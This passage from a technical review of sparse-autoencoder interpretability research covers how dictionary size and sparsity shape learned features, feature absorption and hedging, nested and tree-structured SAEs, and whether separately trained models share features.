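| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, separate latents had taken over most of the words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had a latent for "a" and separate ones for the two-letter beginnings.

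But k rose along with dictionary size. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries k = 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, "a" could have returned in the largest dictionary because of its higher k, and the experiment isn't clear evidence that size alone brings general features back.

Using a high k everywhere can make features less stable. In the first table, k = 128 made the smaller Gemini dictionaries less persistent, although part of the drop may come from comparing them with larger dictionaries that had a lower k. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a higher k made latents less stable across seeds.

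### Dictionaries trained on different text

If atoms belong to the model, dictionaries trained on different text should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 16,384 latents and k = 64. They trained one on the full collection of datasets, one on the datasets built from Wikipedia, one on the rest, and one on each part of a random two-way split. Depending on the pair of dictionaries and the embedding model, 26% to 59% of latents matched by direction, and 22% to 61% matched by activation. Latents that were common in both training sets were much more likely to match.

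The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to each other that capture as much of the variance as possible. At most 15% of principal components matched between collections, and the median was 1%. This shows that similar text does not automatically produce similar directions. But the baseline is easy to beat, because when several components capture nearly the same variance, a small change in the data can rotate them into new directions.

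Dictionaries trained on the same text with different seeds would be a better baseline. The researchers didn't report one at this size, but the figures of 87.0% at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768 suggest that it would fall between the two. Different text therefore probably reduces the overlap further, by an amount that varies from pair to pair. Shared data may also partly explain the highest matches, since the full collection contains the other four datasets and only two of the ten pairs come from deliberately separate datasets.

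Dorrell tested whether a dictionary remains optimal on text unlike its training text. In an optimal L1 dictionary, no latent should fire only when another one does. For an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations on English web text, he found no violations of this rule among about 14 million pairs of latents, and none on English Wikipedia. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. One latent that fired on islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in code. The dictionary was therefore not optimal for these other texts, and training on them would probably produce different latents.

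This affects labels as well as matching. An auditor who labelled the islands latent from web text and then used it to monitor a coding assistant would misinterpret every alert.

The measured difference between two fixed dictionaries can depend on the text used to compare them. Suvorikova and colleagues compared five dictionaries trained on a tiny story-writing model and found that their activations differed by 2.6% more on stories about family than on stories about animals. The effect was small, and tests with ten seeds did not clearly show it in three larger models.

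### How far do the two studies conflict?

The two studies agree on completeness. Leask and colleagues measure how many of the larger dictionary's latents are missing from the smaller one, while Peng and colleagues measure how many of the smaller dictionary's latents survive in the larger one. Even if every latent survived when the dictionary doubled in size, half of the latents in the larger dictionary would be new, so the 43% of novel latents in the GPT-2 comparison is compatible with a growing list of atoms.

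The disagreement is about whether latents in larger dictionaries become more or less composite, and the 0.7 threshold makes the evidence harder to interpret. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and equally strong, "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine of 1/√2, or 0.707, just above the threshold. One-to-one matching could pair them and count "blue" as persistent even though the larger dictionary has no latent that fires on everything blue. The same problem arises in the pet example, where the mixture for all pets has a cosine of 0.87 with "pet and cat". The figure of about 70% for directions may therefore include some latents that have split.

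Comparing activations guards against this mistake. If a third of blue things are squares, the activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a cosine of about 0.58 by the square-root rule, so the pair fails. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 60% to 66% of the latents still passed the activation comparison, so most of the reported persistence probably does not come from pairing features with their own fragments.

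Leask and colleagues also rebuild latents from a large dictionary using parts that resemble the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, rebuilding latents from small dictionaries using those of the largest. For example, they approximated a latent from the 4,096-latent dictionary that fired on many uses of "transform" with 17 latents from the 131,072-latent dictionary, including ones for electrical transformers, the Transformers films and mathematical transformations.

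Fitting one dictionary's latents as combinations of another's cannot show which latents are more basic, because the fit can work in both directions. Adding "blue" and "square" gives "blue square", but adding the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles gives a direction close to "blue", with a cosine similarity of 0.87.

The cosine similarity between related latents is a better clue, since compounds that share a part should have similar directions. For the latents that best detected words beginning with "a" and their two-letter subgroups, Peng and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.144 at 32,768 latents and 0.008 at 131,072. In this family at least, the larger dictionary's latents overlapped less, though k had again doubled between the two.

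Differences in sparsity could explain much of the conflict. Leask and colleagues used the same penalty at every size, and the average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 in dictionaries with 3,072 or more latents. Each larger dictionary therefore had to improve its reconstruction without using more latents per input, which favors compounds. Peng and colleagues quadrupled k over their range of sizes, so general and specific latents could fire together. They expect the compounds in Anthropic's dictionaries to have the same cause, but they did not test those dictionaries.

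The models also differ, since Leask and colleagues studied language model activations token by token, while Peng and colleagues studied one vector per text. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test. An experiment on such a model that varied dictionary size and k separately, with several seeds for each setting and matching by activations, would show whether general features return because the dictionary is larger or because more latents may fire. Until then, the persistence of about 70% applies to embedding models, and the GPT-2 results apply to dictionaries that grow while their sparsity stays the same.

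## Why does a feature sometimes fail to fire where its label says it should?

A latent with a convincing label can still fail to fire on some inputs that the label covers. One cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires instead of a general one on certain inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity pressure in SAE training. It arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child feature and "starts with S" is its parent.

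### Why training rewards a gap

The researchers first reproduced absorption in synthetic data with four features. The features had directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and each feature had a strength of 1 whenever it was present. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three occurred in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them.

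They then made one of the rarer features, the child, occur only with the common one, its parent. The parent's latent kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. On those inputs, only the child's latent fired, and its decoder direction was along the sum of the two features.

This solution has a lower L1 penalty. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, which gives the following activations:

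| Dictionary | Parent alone (20%) | Parent and child (5%) | Expected L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.30 |
| Child latent along the sum | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0.27 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so training prefers the second. The average number of active latents also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25.

Training can reach this solution gradually, because every small step towards it lowers the loss. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the parent's encoder row is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. When both features are present, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 − δ, the child's latent supplies the missing δp, and the reconstruction stays exact. The expected L1 is 0.30 − 0.05δ, which ends at 0.25 because the proof lets the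 child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. With its length fixed at 1, the two activations add up to

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which also falls all the way, from 2 to 1.41.

Sometimes the parent's latent still fires, but too weakly. When the researchers varied the parent's strength, the child's latent could no longer supply the right amount of the parent feature by itself, so the parent's latent fired slightly to make up the difference. With both features at strength 1, the parent's latent had an activation of 0.22 instead of 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. The researchers call this partial absorption. A milder form appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

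TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption still helps them by freeing one of the k active latents. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, trained on 12 synthetic features. By their stated frequencies, the average input contained about 2.14 features, slightly more than k. Consistent with this, Peng and colleagues found that the general latent for words beginning with "a" missed fewer of those words when k was higher.

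### The missing "short"

To look for absorption in a language model, the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, with prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". They also trained a linear probe for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, and the weights of the S probe give a direction for "starts with S".

In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to represent words starting with S. Its F1 score for detecting them is 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires.) But it doesn't fire on "short", even though a probe classifies the word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

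Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

An ablation test showed that the model uses this contribution. The researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the margin between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

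This result could also occur if latent 1085 only encoded which word the model was reading, and the model computed the first letter from that. The researchers therefore removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution and repeated the ablation. The effect largely disappeared, so it came mostly from the "starts with S" component.

To find this gap, an auditor has to start from cases of the concept and check whether latent 6510 fires. Reading only the passages on which it fires would not reveal the gap, because it does not fire on "short".

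### How common is absorption?

Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into a metric:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Most letters have one, but some have several through ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l". An extra latent counts if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
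3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent that does fire on those words. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words and the main latents miss 80 of them. If 50 of those misses meet the test in step 3, the absorption rate is 5%. The metric does not count the other 30 misses as absorption.

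The researchers consider the metric conservative, since it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect. The benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses an adapted metric that counts partial absorption and allows several absorbing latents.

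The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs, among them the full set of Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and L1 and TopK SAEs that the researchers trained on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher absorption rates. The rates also varied widely between letters, so the feature for a particular letter can often fail to fire even when the average rate is low.

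No SAE matched the probes' F1 scores. At low L0, the best latent for a letter tended to be right when it fired but missed many words. At high L0, it caught more words but fired on many wrong ones. The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples of this exact task. But it still shows that the information was present in the activations and that no single latent captured it as well as the probes did.

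Gaps may also explain uneven results when researchers intervene on latents. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another letter's latent. The best dictionaries produced a substantial change on average, but some words changed completely and others not at all. Absorption would have this effect, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing. However, Chanin and colleagues did not test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

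### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Absorption increases with dictionary width, but a dictionary can also be too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes related features together, which they call hedging.

Suppose there is only one latent for the parent and child in the earlier example, with the same direction for its encoder and decoder. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child in 5% of inputs, and the expected squared error is 0.05. Tilting the latent about 13 degrees towards the child lowers the error to 0.038. The child's component is then about a quarter as large as the parent's, as the researchers also found in a trained SAE. A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent the mixing, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilt doesn't make the latent fire more often.

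Hedging can happen even when neither feature implies the other. If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other, which makes that latent less likely to fire when both are present.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both the original and the enlarged version. If the old latents had contained parts of other features, those parts should move into the new latents. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took a large component from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use when linking to stylesheets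 and other files.

No dictionary width avoids both absorption and hedging. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging, which comes from the reconstruction loss, but increases absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity.

### Dictionaries that are too sparse

Allowing too few active latents also mixes features, even when the dictionary has a latent for every feature. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used data generated from 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present per input. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, but with an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The mixed dictionary had a lower squared error (2.73) than the true features did when also limited to five active latents (4.88).

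Better training would not solve this, because the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the correct one. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started an SAE from the correct features and set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from those features. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum.

An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but many latents in the synthetic tests remained correct. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it to the true value during training worked well, but SAEs that started with L0 too low did not fully recover.

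Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so researchers looked for a sign that a dictionary is too sparse. Mixed latents share components, which makes their decoder directions more similar. In synthetic data, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also most useful for classification at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

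The figure of 200 is a rough guide. The similarity curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat over a wide range, and the researchers say the method is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. In the first-letter experiments, the best single latents came from Gemma Scope dictionaries with an L0 between 25 and 100.

A higher L0 may also make a dictionary less reproducible, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2. But some latents that are stable at a low L0 could be mixtures that training reliably produces because they reduce the loss.

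Some researchers use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which the specific features disappear and the general one remains. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study an SAE that pays a fixed penalty λ for each active latent. Suppose k members of a family, such as fruits, are present together, and each consists of a shared direction plus its own part of length α. Separate latents for the fruits cost kλ. A single fruit latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

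$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In all 30 synthetic settings, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value. A dictionary above the threshold would have a reliable latent for fruit and none for apples. This is the opposite of the gap in the "starts with S" latent.

### Nested and tree-structured dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls. It trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. The reconstruction loss is

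$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. General features tend to go into the innermost dictionary, which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the later, more specific latents.

In the parent-and-child example, suppose an inner dictionary contains only the parent's latent. If this latent does not fire when the child is present, the inner dictionary's squared error on those inputs rises from 1 to 2. These inputs make up 5% of the data, so the expected loss rises by 0.05. With λ = 0.1, absorption would reduce the full dictionary's L1 penalty by only about 0.003.

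Bussmann and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that the parent's latent kept firing in a Matryoshka SAE but not in an ordinary one. They also found the same failure in a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent dictionary fired on words for girls and women, including the name "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption than ordinary SAEs but slightly worse reconstruction.

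But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they are prone to hedging. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues noticed that absorption adds a negative component of the child to the parent's encoder, while hedging adds a positive one. They gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects would partly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they trained SAEs with five nested dictionaries, using ten seeds per setting. Making each dictionary's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one gave better results on several benchmarks than either an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and absorption remained low. However, a single weight per level can't balance the two effects for every pair of features.

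In the tree-structured SAEs of Cao, Nhat and colleagues' *Tree SAE* (2026), each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. On GPT-2, these SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. Their main drawback was more dead latents, because a latent whose parent rarely fires has few chances to learn. Cao and colleagues also tested an SAE that selects its latents one after another by matching pursuit. It had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK, so good reconstruction is not evidence that latents fire everywhere their labels apply.

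Forcing two latents to fire together does not ensure that one represents a specific case of the other's concept. In one tree SAE, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat", but its activation on those words was weak and apparently meaningless. Cao and colleagues therefore also check whether both latents' decoder directions align with the child concept. A test for absorption could likewise miss partial absorption if it counts every activation above zero as a success.

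A third approach gives each feature several directions. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) group the latents into blocks of six that switch on and off together, so that one block can represent all the weekdays. They compared these SAEs with three other types on GPT-2, using 24,576 decoder directions, an L0 of 120 and three seeds per type. They measured absorption for ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The table gives averages, with standard deviations across seeds for absorption. A reconstruction score of 100% means the model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations.

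| SAE type | Absorption, ten families | Reconstruction score | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 52.7% ± 18.0% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 55.2% ± 1.4% | 99.7% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 46.4% ± 3.6% | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| Subspace | 23.9% ± 4.4% | 98.7% | 83.2% |

The absorption figures measure how much of a concept's representation comes from latents other than its main ones, so they include cases where the main latents represent only part of the concept. The subspace SAE halves absorption, but it reconstructs slightly less well and its blocks are harder to label. The comparison also treats each block as one unit but counts the latents in the other SAEs separately. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the blocks from six directions to two, absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka figure. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the larger blocks.

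On the first-letter task, the Matryoshka SAE did no better than the BatchTopK SAE, whose main latents failed to fire at all in 21.4% of cases. The figure for the subspace SAE was 8.7%. Bussmann and colleagues reported a clear advantage for Matryoshka SAEs, but at an L0 of 40 and on a different model, so the benefit may depend on sparsity or on the model.

### Gaps that recur in every run

Absorption is a different problem from seed dependence. An absorbed latent can reappear in every run and have gaps in its firing each time, because every run has the same hierarchy and the same pressure for sparsity.

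Dalili and Mahdavi's results support this for some designs. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of absorption on the ten families was 1.4 percentage points for BatchTopK but 18 for TopK. These averages don't show whether the same words were affected each time. A "starts with S" latent can fail to fire on "short" only if the dictionary has a more specific latent that fires instead, and whether it has one may depend on the seed. Latents matched across seeds could therefore have the same label and similar absorption rates but miss different words.

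The usual tests for shared latents may not detect absorption. For example, one dictionary may have separate latents for the parent and child while another has complete absorption. The cosine similarity between their decoder directions is then 1 for the parent and 0.707 for the child. In the solution Chanin and colleagues use in their proof, the similarity between encoder rows is 0.707 for the parent and 1 for the child. Both pairs meet even the strict definition of a shared latent, yet the parent latent fires on every case in the first dictionary and misses a fifth of them in the second.

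High agreement between seeds is therefore no evidence that a latent covers its whole concept. L1 SAEs had the most stable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, even though the L1 penalty directly rewards absorption.

Reducing absorption does not guarantee reproducibility either. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general, but that the same useful features may not reappear in other runs or at other sparsity levels.

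### Do safety-relevant concepts have the same gaps?

First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known and every word implies its first letter. Few concepts that matter to an auditor are this clear-cut. Deception, for example, has no agreed list of cases, depends on context and may extend over many tokens. A probe for deception could also make mistakes, which would make it harder to tell whether the latent missed a case or the probe mislabeled it.

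The cause of absorption also applies beyond spelling. Phishing emails are a kind of deception, so in a dictionary with a phishing latent, a general deception latent could fail to fire on them. The synthetic results suggest that even an imperfect relationship of this kind could weaken the general latent. Dalili and Mahdavi found that absorption also affects categories of meaning, but the members of the ten families they tested are mostly single words or names.

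The closest test on safety concepts, *ActivationReasoning* (2025), measures classification rather than absorption. It covers 14 categories of harmful content, including discrimination, drugs, self-harm and terrorism. As a baseline, it selects the SAE latent that responds most strongly to training examples of each category. These latents scored between 50.7 and 73.6 and averaged 57.9, where random guessing would score about 50. They did worst on abstract categories such as misinformation.

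Absorption could contribute to such low scores if narrower latents fire on many of the harmful passages. The dictionary might also lack a suitable latent, which is the paper's explanation for the categories that scored near chance. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to check the passages each latent missed and see whether more specific latents carried the harmful concept there, as latent 1085 did for the first letter of "short".

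## Do separately trained models learn the same features?

Many researchers expect different models to learn many of the same features, even though two dictionaries trained on one model often contain different features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this idea, known as the universality hypothesis, in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found units that detect curves in four image-recognition networks of different designs, but they described their evidence as anecdotal. If the hypothesis were true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new model's features in it. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

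In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers of the same design from different initial weights, with almost equal accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). They then correlated the units of one network with those of another across a large set of images. In the first layer, correlations between units and their best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some features recurred and others seemed to belong to one network. Groups of units also tended to span the same subspaces in different networks, even when the individual units differed. Gerasimov and colleagues later saw a similar pattern among the unstable latents of a single model.

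### Three claims under one name

Take two models, A and B, that read the same text. "They learn the same features" could mean any of the following:

- Each feature in A has a counterpart in B that fires on the same inputs.
- The features have the same geometry, so that two directions close together in A have counterparts close together in B.
- The whole representation is the same up to a linear map, so that one matrix M and one offset b turn A's activation vector for any input into B's.

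If the last claim were exactly true, and A's activation were a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths fᵢ, then

$$x_B = M x_A + b = \sum_i f_i\,(M d_i) + b.$$

Every feature in A would have a counterpart in B that fired on the same inputs with the same strength. The geometry could still differ, because M can stretch some directions and shrink others.

Two models could also hold the same information and still have SAE dictionaries with many unmatched latents, because each SAE is trained to minimise squared error in reconstructing its own model's activations. If a feature is a tenth as large in one model's activations as in the other's, omitting it adds only a hundredth as much squared error in the first model, so its SAE may leave the feature out.

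### Individual neurons and latents

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that recur. They compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seed, on 100 million tokens of text. For neuron i in one model, they computed the excess correlation

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big),$$

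where ρ is the correlation with neuron j in model m, and ρ̄ is the correlation with a random mixture of the neurons in a layer of that model. Subtracting the second term removes the similarity that would exist even if individual neurons had no special role.

In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5, compared with 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. These universal neurons fired rarely and usually had a clear meaning, such as "the previous token contains a comma" or "this is a medical text". *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ran a similar comparison on five GPT-2 models and reports that ablating such neurons significantly worsened the models' predictions.

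Models could still share features despite such low percentages, because under superposition a feature spans many neurons, and each model may spread it over different ones. Comparing SAE latents avoids this problem. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues correlated the activations of latents from two one-layer transformers on the same text and found latents in both models that responded to the same concepts.

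Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared models with different architectures. One was Pythia 160M, a transformer, and the other was a Mamba model of similar size, which passes information along the text in a running internal state instead of using attention. They trained an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both. For each Pythia latent, they then found the most strongly correlated latent anywhere in the other model, using a million tokens of web text. They also ran two easier comparisons:

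| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAE seed only | 0.81 |
| SAE and model seeds | 0.76 |
| SAE and architecture | 0.74 |

Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity, whereas more than 30% of the Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. These counterparts tended to be at a similar relative depth. For example, a latent in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to have its counterpart near layer 6 of Mamba's 24.

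Most of the near-perfect matches, however, were between very simple latents that fired on single tokens such as a punctuation mark, a prefix or a digit. More complex latents typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and some of these pairs responded to the same theme but differed in which examples activated them most strongly. The overall average is therefore weak evidence about whether separately trained models share a feature for an abstract concept such as deception.

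Choosing the best match from many candidates also raises the scores. Because Mamba has twice as many layers, each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia model. The similarity between architectures may therefore be overstated. Rare latents are especially prone to inflated scores. If two latents each fire on only one token in the sample, and it is the same token, their correlation is 1.

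Similar training data could also explain much of the overlap. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same text and use the same tokenizer, so a shared feature for the comma is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues deliberately kept the data and architecture fixed to create the most favourable conditions for finding universal neurons. Neither study can separate features that any good language model would need from features that come from a particular collection of text. Separating them would require models trained on deliberately different text. The distinction matters less to auditors when a new model has similar training data, but they can't assume the same overlap in, say, a model trained mainly on protein sequences.

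Even a high correlation doesn't prove that two features are the same. Olah and colleagues gave the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies. Both would respond to most photographs of dogs, so distinguishing them would take unusual images, such as a fur coat or a hairless dog.

### Pairing features first and comparing their geometry afterwards

Comparing geometry is harder because the latents in two dictionaries have no common order, and the two models' activation spaces have no common axes. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) dealt with these problems one at a time in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

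They first ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose strongest tokens had nothing in common. For their main results, they also removed cases where several latents shared a partner. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs, using two measures that ignore how each space is rotated.

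Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how closely the pattern of distances between latents in one model matches the pattern between their partners in another. For example, if the "king" and "queen" latents are close together in model A and the "bread" latent is far from both, RSA tests whether the same is true of their partners in model B. It computes the distance between every two latents in each model and correlates the two lists by rank. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main dimensions of each set of directions and finds linear combinations that correlate across the two sets, so it is more permissive than RSA and can give a high score even when one space is a stretched version of the other.

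Paired latents from middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 on SVCCA and 0.195 on RSA. Shuffling the pairs reduced the scores to 0.009 and 0.0004, so the pairing clearly reflects a real similarity between the features. But the RSA score is still low, so the evidence is much stronger for a linear relationship between the two sets of features than for the same geometry.

Pairs of latents with correlated activations can still have a low SVCCA score. Lan and colleagues mention that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of 0.6 could score as low as 0.03. Small groups of related latents gave mixed results. In two Pythia models, 24 pairs of latents for emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs, and 32 pairs for countries scored 0.72, compared with 0.14. In two Gemma models, latents for countries scored 0.39, not significantly higher than the 0.17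 for shuffled pairs.

These scores cover only the pairs that the filters kept, typically about 20% of the total and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. The researchers say that including the pairs for punctuation and similar tokens greatly reduced the scores. Shuffling doesn't correct for this selection, because it uses the same selected latents. The discarded pairs could have completely unrelated geometry without changing the result.

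### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a bolder claim about whole representations. They wrote that networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026), and they expected this even of models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

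Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. An image model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers listed its ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were on both lists. The overlap was larger for stronger language models.

This measure compares inputs rather than features, and it doesn't directly test for a linear map. Suppose one model places three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The second item is the first item's nearest neighbour. If another model doubles the horizontal axis, the second item moves to (2, 0) and the third becomes the nearest. An exact linear map relates the two representations, but the first item has a different nearest neighbour in each.

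Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that other similarity scores can rise simply because models are larger. Some measures give even unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions per sample. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which image, recomputing the best score each time, and taking a high value c from the results as the new zero:

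$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.5 with c at 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between language ability and one widely used global measure of similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the overall geometry.

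*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) draws the dividing line elsewhere, and argues that models share relationships between items more than they share distances, at both small and large scales. The researchers linked all 1,024 items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' networks had in common. Although this measure covers the whole set of items, it also showed agreement above chance for all 204 pairs of models, and agreement tended to rise with model size. Agreement weakened when the lengths of the links had to match as well. Under a rule that gave a shared link about 39% of full credit if its lengths in the two models differed by 10%, the score fell to 35% of its original value, and the score for nearest neighbours fell to 39% of its original value. Stricter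 rules also weakened the trend with model size.

Both studies used the same small set of images, which Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, consider a serious limitation. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so two models can agree because the set contains nothing closer. In a larger set, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose for an image model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the set to 15 million items, the overlap for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion, to 1% of the set. Image and text models therefore agree on broad categories, which Koepke and colleagues would expect from overlapping internet data, but not on finer distinctions. The improvement in agreement with stronger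 language models also levelled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Agreement between models of the same kind held up much better. On the larger sets, pairs of language models and pairs of image models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours. In a test on detailed captions, six language models from different families ranked the distances between captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These are far higher than the RSA score of 0.195 for pairs of latents. The two studies used different models and compared different things, but the contrast suggests that language models can arrange texts in much the same way even when their dictionaries divide that arrangement differently.

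Critics also question what the models are supposed to be converging to. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on this, and that alignment is linked to performance only under the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that embeddings align, but objects that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events in the world, because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlation cannot settle what a representation is about. As with the fur detector, a unit that responds to dogs and fur coats may represent either "dog" with some mistakes or "dog or fur coat" with none, and the same problem applies to whole models.

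### One dictionary for several models

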